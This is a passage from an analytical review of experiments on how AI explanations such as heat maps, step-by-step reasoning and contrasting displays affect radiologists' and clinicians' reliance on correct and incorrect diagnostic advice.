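|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 6 breast radiologists | 101 radiologists | 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists | 28 clinicians, including 17 radiologists |
| **Task** | Grade 200 mammograms | Diagnose 20 patients from a short text and CT or MRI scans | Diagnose 8 chest X-rays | Classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, 10 per condition |
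| **Explanation** | Heat map | Step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five diagnoses with reasons | Box on the X-ray, or similar past cases | Probabilities, then tumour location |
| **Comparison** | Advice only, no AI | Short answer, no AI | One explanation against the other | Advice only, no AI |
| **Wrong advice** | 30%, altered by the researchers | 20% to 35%, depending on the format | 25% | About 19% in the AI's own testing |

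### Altered mammogram grades

The six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, graded the same 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's grade, and finally with its grade and a Grad-CAM heat map. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers shifted the AI's grade by one category on 30% of the mammograms without telling the radiologists. The researchers wanted the errors to be plausible but not obvious.

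The AI's grades resembled those of BI-RADS, the scale for mammograms, where a difference of one category can change what happens to the patient. A woman in category 3 (probably benign) usually has another scan in a few months, while a woman in category 4 (suspicious) usually has a biopsy.

For half of the judgements on altered mammograms, the radiologist saw the AI's grade before deciding, and the researchers counted how often she followed it. For the other half, she graded first, and they counted how often she then moved from a correct grade towards the AI's wrong one.

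| Judgements on altered mammograms | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI's grade shown first: followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI's grade shown second: revised towards it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

This effect is large and was measured against advice alone, so it is the strongest result in favour of heat maps among these experiments. Radiologists often differ by one category even without AI, so some of the 65 might have chosen the altered grade anyway. But that would raise the figures in both columns, so it could not explain the fall between them.

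The order of the sessions could explain part of it. All six radiologists saw the heat maps last, after reading every mammogram twice and spending a session with an AI whose grades were wrong on nearly a third of the cases. Either experience could have made them more willing to overrule the AI, even without a heat map. A month's gap makes individual images harder to remember but does not undo what a reader has learned about the system.

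The published statistics are also hard to reconcile with the counts. An odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without the heat map, and a value of 1 means no difference. The counts for grades shown first give an odds ratio of 0.38, but the researchers' adjusted model gives 0.56, which would mean a fall in the error rate from 36.1% to about 24% instead of 17.8%. The model's confidence interval, 0.44 to 0.71, is also much narrower than expected from 360 judgements. The model may have included other cases. Both odds ratios favour the heat maps, but the reduction in errors may be closer to a third than a half.

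On the mammograms the researchers did not alter, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with the advice and heat map together. That gain includes any effect the advice would have had without the heat map.

### Whether the heat maps were genuine

AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers altered the AI's grades and made the maps with Grad-CAM. It does not report whether they redrew the maps to match the altered grades, and the meaning of the result depends a good deal on whether they did.

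Suppose the model correctly puts a small mass in category 4 and the researchers change the displayed grade to 3. If they leave the map unchanged, it still comes from the model's original reading and highlights the mass. A radiologist who looks at the highlighted area will be looking at the evidence against the altered grade. The map would help less if the model had really underrated the mass, because the map and the grade would then come from the same faulty reading.

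The researchers could also have redrawn the map, since Grad-CAM can produce one for any category that a model scores. But neighbouring grades depend on many of the same features, so a map for category 3 might well mark the same mass. To learn whether radiologists can use an incorrect explanation to recognise wrong advice, the researchers would have needed maps that marked the wrong place.

Whether the map was untouched or redrawn, the model itself had not made the mistake. A real system could fail similarly if its developers set the threshold between two grades badly, so that a sound reading led to the wrong category. But models often give wrong advice because they have missed something or responded to something irrelevant. The hospital clinicians who saw advice from biased models faced that kind of failure, and heat maps did little or nothing to protect them from it.

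The halving is therefore good evidence that a map from a sound model can help specialists resist a wrong grade, but only weak evidence that a map helps them spot a model's own errors. A direct test would use naturally occurring errors, each shown with the map the model produced for it.

### Five diagnoses or one line of reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues used errors that a model had actually made. Their 101 US radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The cases came from a series of picture puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal gives its readers multiple-choice answers, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis, and only fully correct answers counted.

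The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups, one of which worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, in a version from early 2024, in one of three formats:

- **Short answer.** One diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- **List.** The five most likely diagnoses in order, with a brief reason for or against each.
- **Step by step.** One diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it, a format known as chain of thought.

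In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of disease in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The step-by-step version gave the correct diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The short answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The list had "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma. Asking for a different format changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

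The same thing happened across the 20 cases. The table gives the AI's accuracy, the radiologists' accuracy relative to the group without AI, and how often the radiologists followed the advice, which means giving the same diagnosis as the AI or, for the list, choosing its first diagnosis.

| | Short answer | List | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% (80% anywhere in the list) | 80% |
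| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed right advice, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right advice, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Followed wrong advice, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI (p = 0.001). It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list group by 9.7 points (p = 0.004).

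The short answer included some reasoning as well as advice. It averaged 63 words, and in the case of the woman with the eye tumour it cited the masses in her liver as a sign of cancer that had spread. So the 7.2 points measure the benefit of fuller reasons over brief ones, and the benefit over a diagnosis alone might be larger or smaller.

### Where the step-by-step advantage came from

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a release from LMU München, where several of the researchers work, adds that short answers and mere lists can encourage misplaced trust. The figures support this for lists but not for short answers, because radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether they saw a short answer or step-by-step reasons.

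The counts for these two formats are reconstructed from the group sizes and percentages. Radiologists given short answers accepted a correct diagnosis in 320 of their 480 judgements (66.7%). Those given step-by-step reasons did so in 340 of 460 (73.9%). This 7.2-point gap is the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups.

More than half of that gap came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave short answers. At the short-answer group's rate of acceptance, one more right case adds 4.4 points. The remaining 2.8 points came from radiologists accepting right advice more readily. Both groups gained about the same amount from cases they got right despite wrong advice. The step-by-step group had four cases with wrong advice and the short-answer group had five, so the step-by-step group may have corrected a slightly larger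 share of them.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. Correct answers to the four cases with wrong advice therefore added at most 6 of a possible 20 percentage points to its score, so these radiologists found the right diagnosis less than a third of the time when the AI was wrong. They copied its mistake 30% of the time and made a different mistake at least 39% of the time.

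Two of the researchers' checks address the AI's unequal accuracy. In a regression that accounts for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group (p = 0.016), but a regression cannot fully correct for the AI being wrong about different patients in each format. The other check keeps only the cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were either correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. The percentages are consistent with there being eight such cases. On these, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with short answers, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with lists, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The researchers object that this check leaves out the cases where the AI's support mattered most. That is fair, but those are also the cases where the formats gave different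 advice.

The remaining results are still fairly good news for specialists. Step-by-step reasons did not noticeably increase over-reliance, whereas written explanations seemed to do so among the less specialised readers of chest X-rays. Faulty reasons also did not make radiologists reject correct advice. By the reconstructed counts, half of the 16 correct diagnoses in the step-by-step format had an explanation that the researchers counted as incorrect, and radiologists accepted 94% of those diagnoses. This differs from the XAI halo effect, though it could also mean that radiologists paid little attention to the details. With only four cases of wrong advice, the experiment could have missed an increase or decrease in over-reliance of around 10 points.

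The list did worst, and radiologists followed its first diagnosis at least 63% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses seem to cover every possibility, so doctors stop looking for others. They cite earlier research in which people shown a branching diagram of possible causes did not notice that some were missing. They also write that lists lack explicit reasoning, but their lists gave reasons for each diagnosis and were slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations.

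The kind of mistake may matter as much as the format. "Metastatic carcinoma" is close to the truth for the woman with the eye tumour, and a radiologist could easily write it without being influenced by the list. The list format also had seven wrong first diagnoses, compared with four or five in the other formats, and some of these may have been similar near misses. In three of the seven, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so a feeling that the list was complete would not explain why a reader chose the first. Showing the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the kind of mistake.

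### Boxes and similar past cases

Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of AI explanation on chest X-rays. One was a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other was a set of similar images from earlier patients. Each physician first looked at the X-ray without AI, then saw the advice and accepted, changed or rejected it. RSNA gives the average accuracy.

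| | Box | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was right, doctors were significantly more accurate with the boxes than with the similar cases. When it was wrong, accuracy was very low with both, and the 2.5-point difference was not significant. If about half of the wrong advice came with each explanation, that difference is only five or six answers. On these figures, doctors relied on the AI about as much when it showed similar cases as when it pointed to an area of an X-ray, although RSNA's release opens with a warning that they may rely too much on the second kind.

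The main evidence for the warning is a measure the researchers call "simple trust", which is roughly how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice. They describe it as reliance without verification, and it was higher with boxes, even when the AI was wrong. But a physician can check a box at a glance, whereas comparing an X-ray with several others takes time, so a quick decision need not be careless. It is more worrying that physicians did not spend noticeably longer on wrong advice than on right advice, because they would probably have slowed down if they had often sensed a mistake.

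It is unclear how much of the physicians' low accuracy on cases with wrong advice was due to the AI. The release gives no accuracy figures for their first look at the X-ray, and some of these cases may have been difficult anyway. The experiment also had no advice-only group, so the boxes' 7.5-point advantage could mean that boxes help, that similar cases distract, or both.

A box is also an unusual explanation because it gives part of the finding itself, the location of the pneumonia. When the AI is right, the box saves the doctor from searching for the pneumonia, and the gain may reflect only that. When the AI is wrong, the box directs her to a place on the film but gives her no reason to think the shadow there is something else.

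### Tumour locations and lower accuracy

In the breast cancer experiment, showing the location seemed to do harm. Rezaeian and colleagues had the 28 clinicians work through five sets of ten images in a fixed order, starting without AI and getting more information at each later stage. Clinicians either said they agreed with the AI's diagnosis or gave their own.

| Stage | Information from the AI | Accuracy |
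|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnosis only | 73.6% |
| 2 | Diagnosis and the probability of each category | 74.1% |
| 3 | The same, with the estimated location of the tumour | 66.3% |
| 4 | The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% |

Accuracy at the third and fourth stages was significantly lower than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.005 and p = 0.009), but still significantly higher than without AI. The researchers suggest that too much information confused the clinicians. This fits the results from the fourth stage, where clinicians found the advice harder to understand, took longer over each image and agreed with the AI less often.

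It does not fit the third stage, where accuracy was lowest. Agreement, trust, decision time and ease of understanding were about the same there as at the first stage, so the clinicians seem to have followed the AI as much as before but been right less often.

A simpler explanation is that the AI made more mistakes on the images used at the third stage. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report how many of the ten suggestions were right at each stage, or whether the clinicians saw the same ten images each time. If the sets differed, one extra wrong suggestion could explain the whole drop, because each image is 10% of the score. If the images were the same, clinicians may have been tired by their fourth or fifth time through them.

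The locations may still have caused the drop. An outline around a harmless lump could make it look more like a tumour, and an outline in the wrong place could lead a clinician to reject a correct diagnosis. Without separate results for right and wrong advice, it is impossible to tell whether either happened. This experiment is the weakest of the four as evidence about explanations and should carry little weight against the others.

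### Experience and the share of wrong advice

Much of the disagreement among the four experiments comes from their making different comparisons. The next table shows results for right and wrong advice separately where possible.

| | Compared with | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (Pesapane and colleagues) | Advice only | Compared only with no AI | Followed it about half as often |
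| Step-by-step reasons (Spitzer and colleagues) | Short answer | Followed it slightly more often | No clear difference |
| Box (Prinster and colleagues) | Similar past cases | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Tumour location (Rezaeian and colleagues) | Advice only | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |

Specialists made better use of correct advice when it came with boxes or step-by-step reasons, but neither clearly changed what they did with wrong advice. Heat maps stand out because they protected specialists from wrong advice in the mammography experiment.

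Expertise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since radiologists made up most of the participants in all four experiments. It does make readers less likely to follow wrong advice. Without heat maps, the two least experienced mammogram readers followed the AI's altered grade 41.7% of the time when it came first, and the two most experienced did so 30.0% of the time. With heat maps, these rates fell to 20.0% and about 17%. Researchers reported that the novices gained most, but the error rate fell by about half in each group. Each percentage comes from 60 judgements made by two people, so it could easily reflect individual habits.

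An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows the effect of experience more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, summarises the results. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

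| Readers | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers, who averaged about 15 years of practice, were 37 points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Some of that gap reflects help from the right suggestions, because the comparison is not with cases read without AI.

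Experience seems to matter less for whether an explanation helps. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment benefited from step-by-step advice even on cases from their own subspecialty, where they scored 13 points higher than radiologists without AI (p = 0.003). With short answers from the AI, the gain was 7.9 points (p = 0.057). In an earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, marks on the image significantly helped internal medicine and emergency physicians but helped radiologists only slightly. Prinster and colleagues found that when the AI was right, boxes helped people without expertise in the task mainly if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped experts mainly if it was low. Experts may already agree with a confident diagnosis and need a pointer only for a doubtful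 one, though the experiment did not test this.

The share of wrong advice does not distinguish the experiments either, since it was between about a fifth and a third in all four. Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that a mammography system in routine use would be wrong far less often. Half of their mammograms also showed cancer, which is rare in screening. Readers who rarely see wrong advice may be less alert to it, with or without a heat map.

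### Whether the explanation exposes the error

The most plausible reason for the unusual mammography result is that the heat maps may have shown readers something that conflicted with the altered grade. An explanation can help readers reject wrong advice only if it gives them a reason to, and the other explanations seldom did. A box around a shadow could mean pneumonia or several other diseases. GPT-4's step-by-step reasons led to its diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis was right. Spitzer and colleagues found no case in which correct reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, so radiologists could have caught the false step, but they copied wrong diagnoses about as often as they would have after seeing only a short answer.

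Dratsch and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation because it closely resembles Pesapane and colleagues'. Radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The researchers had chosen which wrong grades it would suggest, and 30% of its suggestions in the main part were wrong. A picture of the screen in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* shows that it also displayed a heat map, which readers could turn off. Wrong suggestions still had a very large effect. All the readers had the heat map available, so it may have prevented an even larger one. But a heat map is clearly not enough by itself to protect readers from wrong advice, and what it marks when the advice is wrong is likely to be decisive.

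Another pilot experiment with mammograms also found little protection against wrong AI suggestions. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) tested explanations combined with short videos about AI. Depending on their group, radiologists watched a video on AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both, or no video, before reading 15 mammograms. They tended to follow right and wrong suggestions alike, whatever explanation or video they had seen, according to a summary in the newsletter Veterinary View Box. The pilot was not designed to detect small differences.

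Manipulating the advice does not by itself make explanations look protective. Prinster and colleagues used a simulated AI with planned errors, and their boxes offered no clear protection compared with similar past cases. Manipulation matters when it changes the advice but not the explanation, because the two can then contradict each other in a way that a real system's output often would not. In the insulin experiment, He and colleagues created the same problem in reverse by scrambling the explanation and leaving the dose unchanged.

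Missed cancers are the most dangerous errors in breast screening, and explanations can reveal the least about them, because the AI puts no mark on a tumour it overlooks and its marks elsewhere may draw attention away. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, readers found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI's marks had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these mammograms less often and for shorter periods. They took 34 seconds to read a mammogram with four or more marks and 25 seconds to read one with none. Step-by-step reasons could in principle help more than marks here, because a written account can list the areas that the AI examined and found normal, for a radiologist to check. None of these experiments tested that on missed cancers.

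## Explanations designed to make clinicians doubt the advice

Most explanations give reasons to accept the advice, and in several experiments they led readers to accept wrong advice more often. Some researchers have therefore built displays that make clinicians slower to accept advice. They hope that a clinician who has to stop and weigh the evidence will notice wrong advice that she would otherwise follow.

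In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) call this approach "frictional AI". Friction is anything that makes a program slower or harder to use. Software designers usually try to remove it, but Cabitza and colleagues argue for keeping some, because a ready-made diagnosis encourages what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as fast, intuitive thinking rather than slow, analytic thinking. A system can encourage slow thinking by withholding its answer, presenting arguments for opposite diagnoses, showing similar past cases, or making the clinician decide before she sees the advice.

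The medical experiments on these designs are mostly small, and several come from Cabitza's own group in Milan. In the puzzle and architecture experiments, faulty explanations may have raised doubt by accident. Raising doubt on purpose is just as harmful when the advice is right, because clinicians may then reject it.

### When doubt pays

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians would normally follow all its advice. A new display makes them doubt it, so they reject 10% of the right advice, which adds 8 errors, and 30% of the wrong advice, which removes 6. They are three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but they make 2 more errors than before.

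Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the share of right advice that the display makes clinicians reject, and *w* the share of wrong advice that it makes them replace with the right answer. The display adds *a* × *r* errors per case and removes (1 − *a*) × *w*. It therefore reduces errors only if

*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. When the AI is right in 80% of cases, the odds are 4 to 1, so the display has to turn clinicians away from wrong advice at more than four times the rate it turns them away from right advice. The next table applies the same invented display (*r* = 10%, *w* = 30%) to AI systems of different accuracy.

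| AI's accuracy | Ratio *w*/*r* needed to break even | Change in errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 fewer |
| 75% | 3 | None |
| 80% | 4 | 2 more |
| 90% | 9 | 6 more |
| 95% | 19 | 8 more |

Explanations designed to make clinicians doubt the advice will look much better in an experiment where half the advice is wrong than they would with an accurate system.

Rejecting wrong advice also isn't enough to remove an error, because the clinician still has to find the right answer. If the only question is whether a bone is broken, rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one, but in an open diagnosis it often leaves several other possible answers. If the clinicians in the example found the right diagnosis only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, the display would remove 3 errors instead of 6, and the net loss would be 5.

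The original display would still be worth having if each error it removed were more than a third worse than each one it added.

### Similar cases in place of a verdict

Cabitza and colleagues call an explanation "pro-hoc" when it replaces the advice instead of following it. They tested the idea on 16 orthopaedic doctors, ten of them spine specialists and six still in training, who looked for fractured vertebrae in 18 X-rays. Each doctor first decided without help. The system then showed three earlier X-rays with known diagnoses. Two were the most similar X-rays that shared the doctor's diagnosis, and the third was the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. The system gave no advice, and the doctor decided again.

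Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, not a significant change (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 decisions, correcting 11 errors and making 5 new ones. As in the puzzle experiment, the researchers used a test meant for separate groups. A paired test gives a p-value of about 0.21.

The doctors received no AI advice, so their accuracy on right and wrong advice can't be measured. But the trade-off also applies to their own first answers, of which 227 were right and 61 wrong. After seeing the similar cases, they abandoned 2.2% of the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is about 8, above the break-even ratio of 3.7, so the display passed the test in this sample, by a margin of six decisions. However, no group took a second look without the similar cases, and a second look alone might have corrected some of the errors.

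Only the specialists seem to have benefited. The published rates imply that they corrected ten errors and made two new ones, while the trainees corrected one and made three. For the specialists, that is eight fewer errors in 180 decisions, or about one in 22. Cabitza and colleagues write that the display helped specialists avoid one mistake in every six decisions, but they calculated that figure from how widely the doctors' scores varied, not from a direct count of errors. The trainees still rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did. Cabitza and colleagues also suggest in their recommendations that less experienced readers may gain more accuracy, which is the reverse of their result.

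The display may have changed so few decisions because it did little to challenge the doctor's first answer. Two of the three X-rays always supported that answer, even when it was wrong. When doctors' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Cabitza and colleagues regard this as a benefit, but a display meant to provoke reflection should not reassure a doctor who is wrong.

Similar cases can also mislead doctors, much as wrong advice does. One patient had a fracture that is hard to see on a plain X-ray, and the most similar earlier X-rays came from people without fractures. Another patient had no fracture, but the most similar X-ray came from someone who did. A doctor who reasoned by similarity would have moved towards the wrong answer in both cases.

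Withholding the AI's verdict also means that doctors cannot benefit from it when it is right. A group given ordinary advice would have shown how much benefit they lost.

### Evidence for and against the advice

In *Let Me Think!*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) kept the AI's advice and added material meant to raise doubts about it. Doctors reading orthopaedic X-rays saw the AI's diagnosis with two similar past cases, each with a heat map. The AI had given the same diagnosis in both past cases, but was right in one and wrong in the other.

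This did not significantly improve accuracy, although the more experienced doctors valued it highly. The abstract gives no separate results for right and wrong advice.

The gain might be small because every case comes with one past success and one past failure, so the number of examples doesn't indicate whether the AI is right this time. The display can help only if the doctor can see when the present X-ray resembles the failure more than the success. A doctor who can't see this may doubt right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio *w*/*r* would then be about 1, and the display would add errors with any AI that is right more than half the time.

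### Two competing diagnoses

"Judicial" displays present opposing cases and leave the clinician to judge between them. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe two versions in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*. In the "Alternative" version, one system proposes two diagnoses and justifies each. In the "Antagonist" version, two systems each promote a different diagnosis.

The researchers planned to compare the two judicial displays with ordinary advice, using medical students and clinicians from the University of Milan. Each participant would diagnose ten patients in cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The first five cases would come with a single recommendation and an explanation, and the other five with one of the judicial displays. The researchers wrote the judicial explanations to be persuasive. They also planned to measure how far participants felt that the decisions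 were their own.

Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they presented the study in June 2025. They acknowledge that the fixed order will make the comparison hard to interpret even with complete data.

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler judicial display. They asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty, first alone and then with two heat maps, one for each of the opposing diagnoses. Accuracy improved significantly among experienced participants on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced participants benefited less, and the researchers suggest that the display may have overloaded them.

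The abstract also reports an overall accuracy increase of 0.24 but gives no unit. If this means 24 percentage points, the increase is more than ten times the gain from similar cases. It could instead be a standardised effect size, which would be much less impressive. The significant result comes from one subgroup on one type of case, with a p-value just below 0.05, and the experiment compared people only with their own first attempt.

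Heat maps for opposing diagnoses are also hard to make well. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, Pe, Bortolotto and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of making heat maps for vertebral fractures. The maps from a generative method overlapped most with clinicians' own assessments, but that doesn't mean they accurately show what drove the model's output.

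A judicial display hides how the AI ranked the answers. In a yes-or-no task such as fracture detection, it presents a case for each answer, so the clinician can't tell which one the AI ranked higher. When there are more possible diagnoses, showing the top two still narrows the choice. Suppose the AI's first choice is right in 80% of cases and one of its top two is right in 90%. A clinician who always follows the first choice is right 80% of the time. To match that without knowing the order, she must choose correctly in about 89% of the cases where the pair includes the right diagnosis. Experienced readers may manage this more often than beginners, which would be consistent with the results for vertebral fractures.

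Opposing explanations may also help people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person is likely to make. In an experiment with 628 people on a non-medical task, these explanations improved participants' later decisions without AI more than one-sided explanations did, and did not lower accuracy while the AI was available. Unlike these explanations, Fregosi and colleagues' display does not show which of the two diagnoses the AI favours.

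### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

A simpler way to make clinicians doubt the advice is to ask them to. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this on 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. The program they used questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room, summarises their symptoms and lists ten possible diagnoses. The physicians read 20 of these summaries and lists, with three minutes for each. They could name up to three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as right if any of them was correct.

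Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list, which it was for exactly half the patients. These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of the patients correctly, compared with 46% for the others (p = 0.27). The confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. This makes the 15-point gain the researchers had planned for very unlikely, but doesn't rule out a small benefit.

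The paper gives no separate diagnostic accuracy for good and bad lists. It does show how well the ten physicians judged the lists.

| Physicians' judgement | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "It is not on the list" | 13 | 36 |

The physicians doubted 13% of the good lists and 36% of the bad ones, a ratio of 2.8. If every doubt had changed the final answer, and every justified doubt had led to the right one, asking the question would have raised accuracy with any AI that was right less than about 73% of the time. This AI was right on 50% of the test cases and 45% of the 381 hospital cases from which the researchers drew them, so under those assumptions the physicians should have become more accurate.

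Doubting the list probably did not help these physicians because they still had to find the missing diagnosis, which is hard, especially in three minutes. Physicians in the other group could also have had some of the same doubts without being prompted.

Asking physicians whether each list contained the diagnosis may even have increased their trust in the AI. Those who were asked typically estimated its accuracy at 72.5% afterwards, compared with 45% in the other group, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). They had answered yes in 151 of 200 cases, so they were mostly expressing trust when they answered.

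Sakamoto and colleagues also found that physicians diagnosed 54.5% of patients correctly when they had judged the list correctly, and 20.8% when they had misjudged it. Medical knowledge could account for both the better judgement and the better diagnosis, because a physician who recognises acute appendicitis will name it and will also see that it is on the list. The difference therefore doesn't show that judging the AI better improves diagnosis.

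### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice is one of the most popular forms of friction, because it gives them their own answer to compare with the advice. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) compared this order with showing the advice from the start. Accuracy was higher in both experiments when the advice came first.

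In one study, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 240 knee MRI scans, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They saw the advice first for half the scans and decided first for the other half. In each half, 60 scans came with the advice and a Grad-CAM heat map, and 60 came with the advice alone.

In the other experiment, 44 cardiology trainees and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the ECGs. The researchers randomly assigned 23 readers to see the AI's advice before deciding and 21 to decide before seeing it. Everyone saw a written explanation at the end and could then revise their answer. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant.

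The table gives accuracy over all cases, right and wrong advice together.

| | Knee scans, less expert | Knee scans, more expert | ECGs, trainees | ECGs, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77% | 81% | 45% | 66% |
| Decide first, advice only | 84% | 85% | 63% | 68% |
| Decide first, advice with explanation | 73% | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| AI first, advice only | 81% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| AI first, advice with explanation | 83% | 86% | 82% | 82% |

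The effect of order was significant for the knee scans (p = 0.033), but it came entirely from the heat maps. With the advice alone, radiologists did as well or slightly better when they decided first, but with heat maps they scored 6 to 10 points lower when they decided first. The paper does not describe rotating the scans between conditions, so one set of scans may have been harder.

For the ECGs, the advantage of seeing the AI first was much larger (p < 0.001), and among trainees it is hard to explain by the order alone. Trainees were right on 45% of the ECGs without AI. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, a trainee who accepted all the right advice and kept her own answer whenever the advice was wrong would score 83.5%. The trainees who saw the AI first scored 83%, so they would have had to tell right advice from wrong almost perfectly. More likely, they were better readers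 than the trainees in the other group, or the AI's mistakes fell on easy ECGs. Nobody measured how well the trainees who saw the AI first read ECGs without it.

Deciding first could still lower accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people cling to an answer once they have given it. This would hurt a trainee who is right 45% of the time when the AI is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI is right nearly three times as often as the trainee in cases where only one of them is right. For a specialist who is right 66% of the time, the odds are close to even. Deciding first therefore raises doubt about correct advice most often among less accurate clinicians, who need the advice most.

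The size of this effect is still uncertain. In the dermatology experiment, the two orders produced almost the same final accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues still recommend that clinicians occasionally decide first, because this shows whether their skills are declining.

### Heat maps and the white-box paradox

The same experiments provide some evidence for the white-box paradox. When radiologists decided first, adding heat maps to the advice lowered accuracy by 11 points among the less expert and 5 points among the more expert. Neither the overall effect of explanations (p = 0.095) nor any comparison between individual conditions was statistically significant.

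The stronger evidence is that radiologists who had been right stuck to their answer significantly less often when the AI's wrong advice came with a heat map. ECG readers who decided first were also significantly less likely to keep a correct answer after reading the written explanation. However, the explanation made them more willing to adopt correct advice after an initial mistake, so their average accuracy rose slightly.

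These ECG readers had already answered twice before they saw the explanation, and some may have changed their minds because they had another chance to answer. The radiologists saw the heat map together with the advice, so their results don't have this weakness. Those results suggest that committing to an answer first is not enough to protect a clinician from a persuasive explanation.

### Traffic lights for a language model's advice

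The most encouraging result comes from a display that gives a different warning for each case. The display is a nudge, a small change in how a choice appears that steers people without restricting them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. All the physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

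One group of physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues. The first cue stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light in a matching colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

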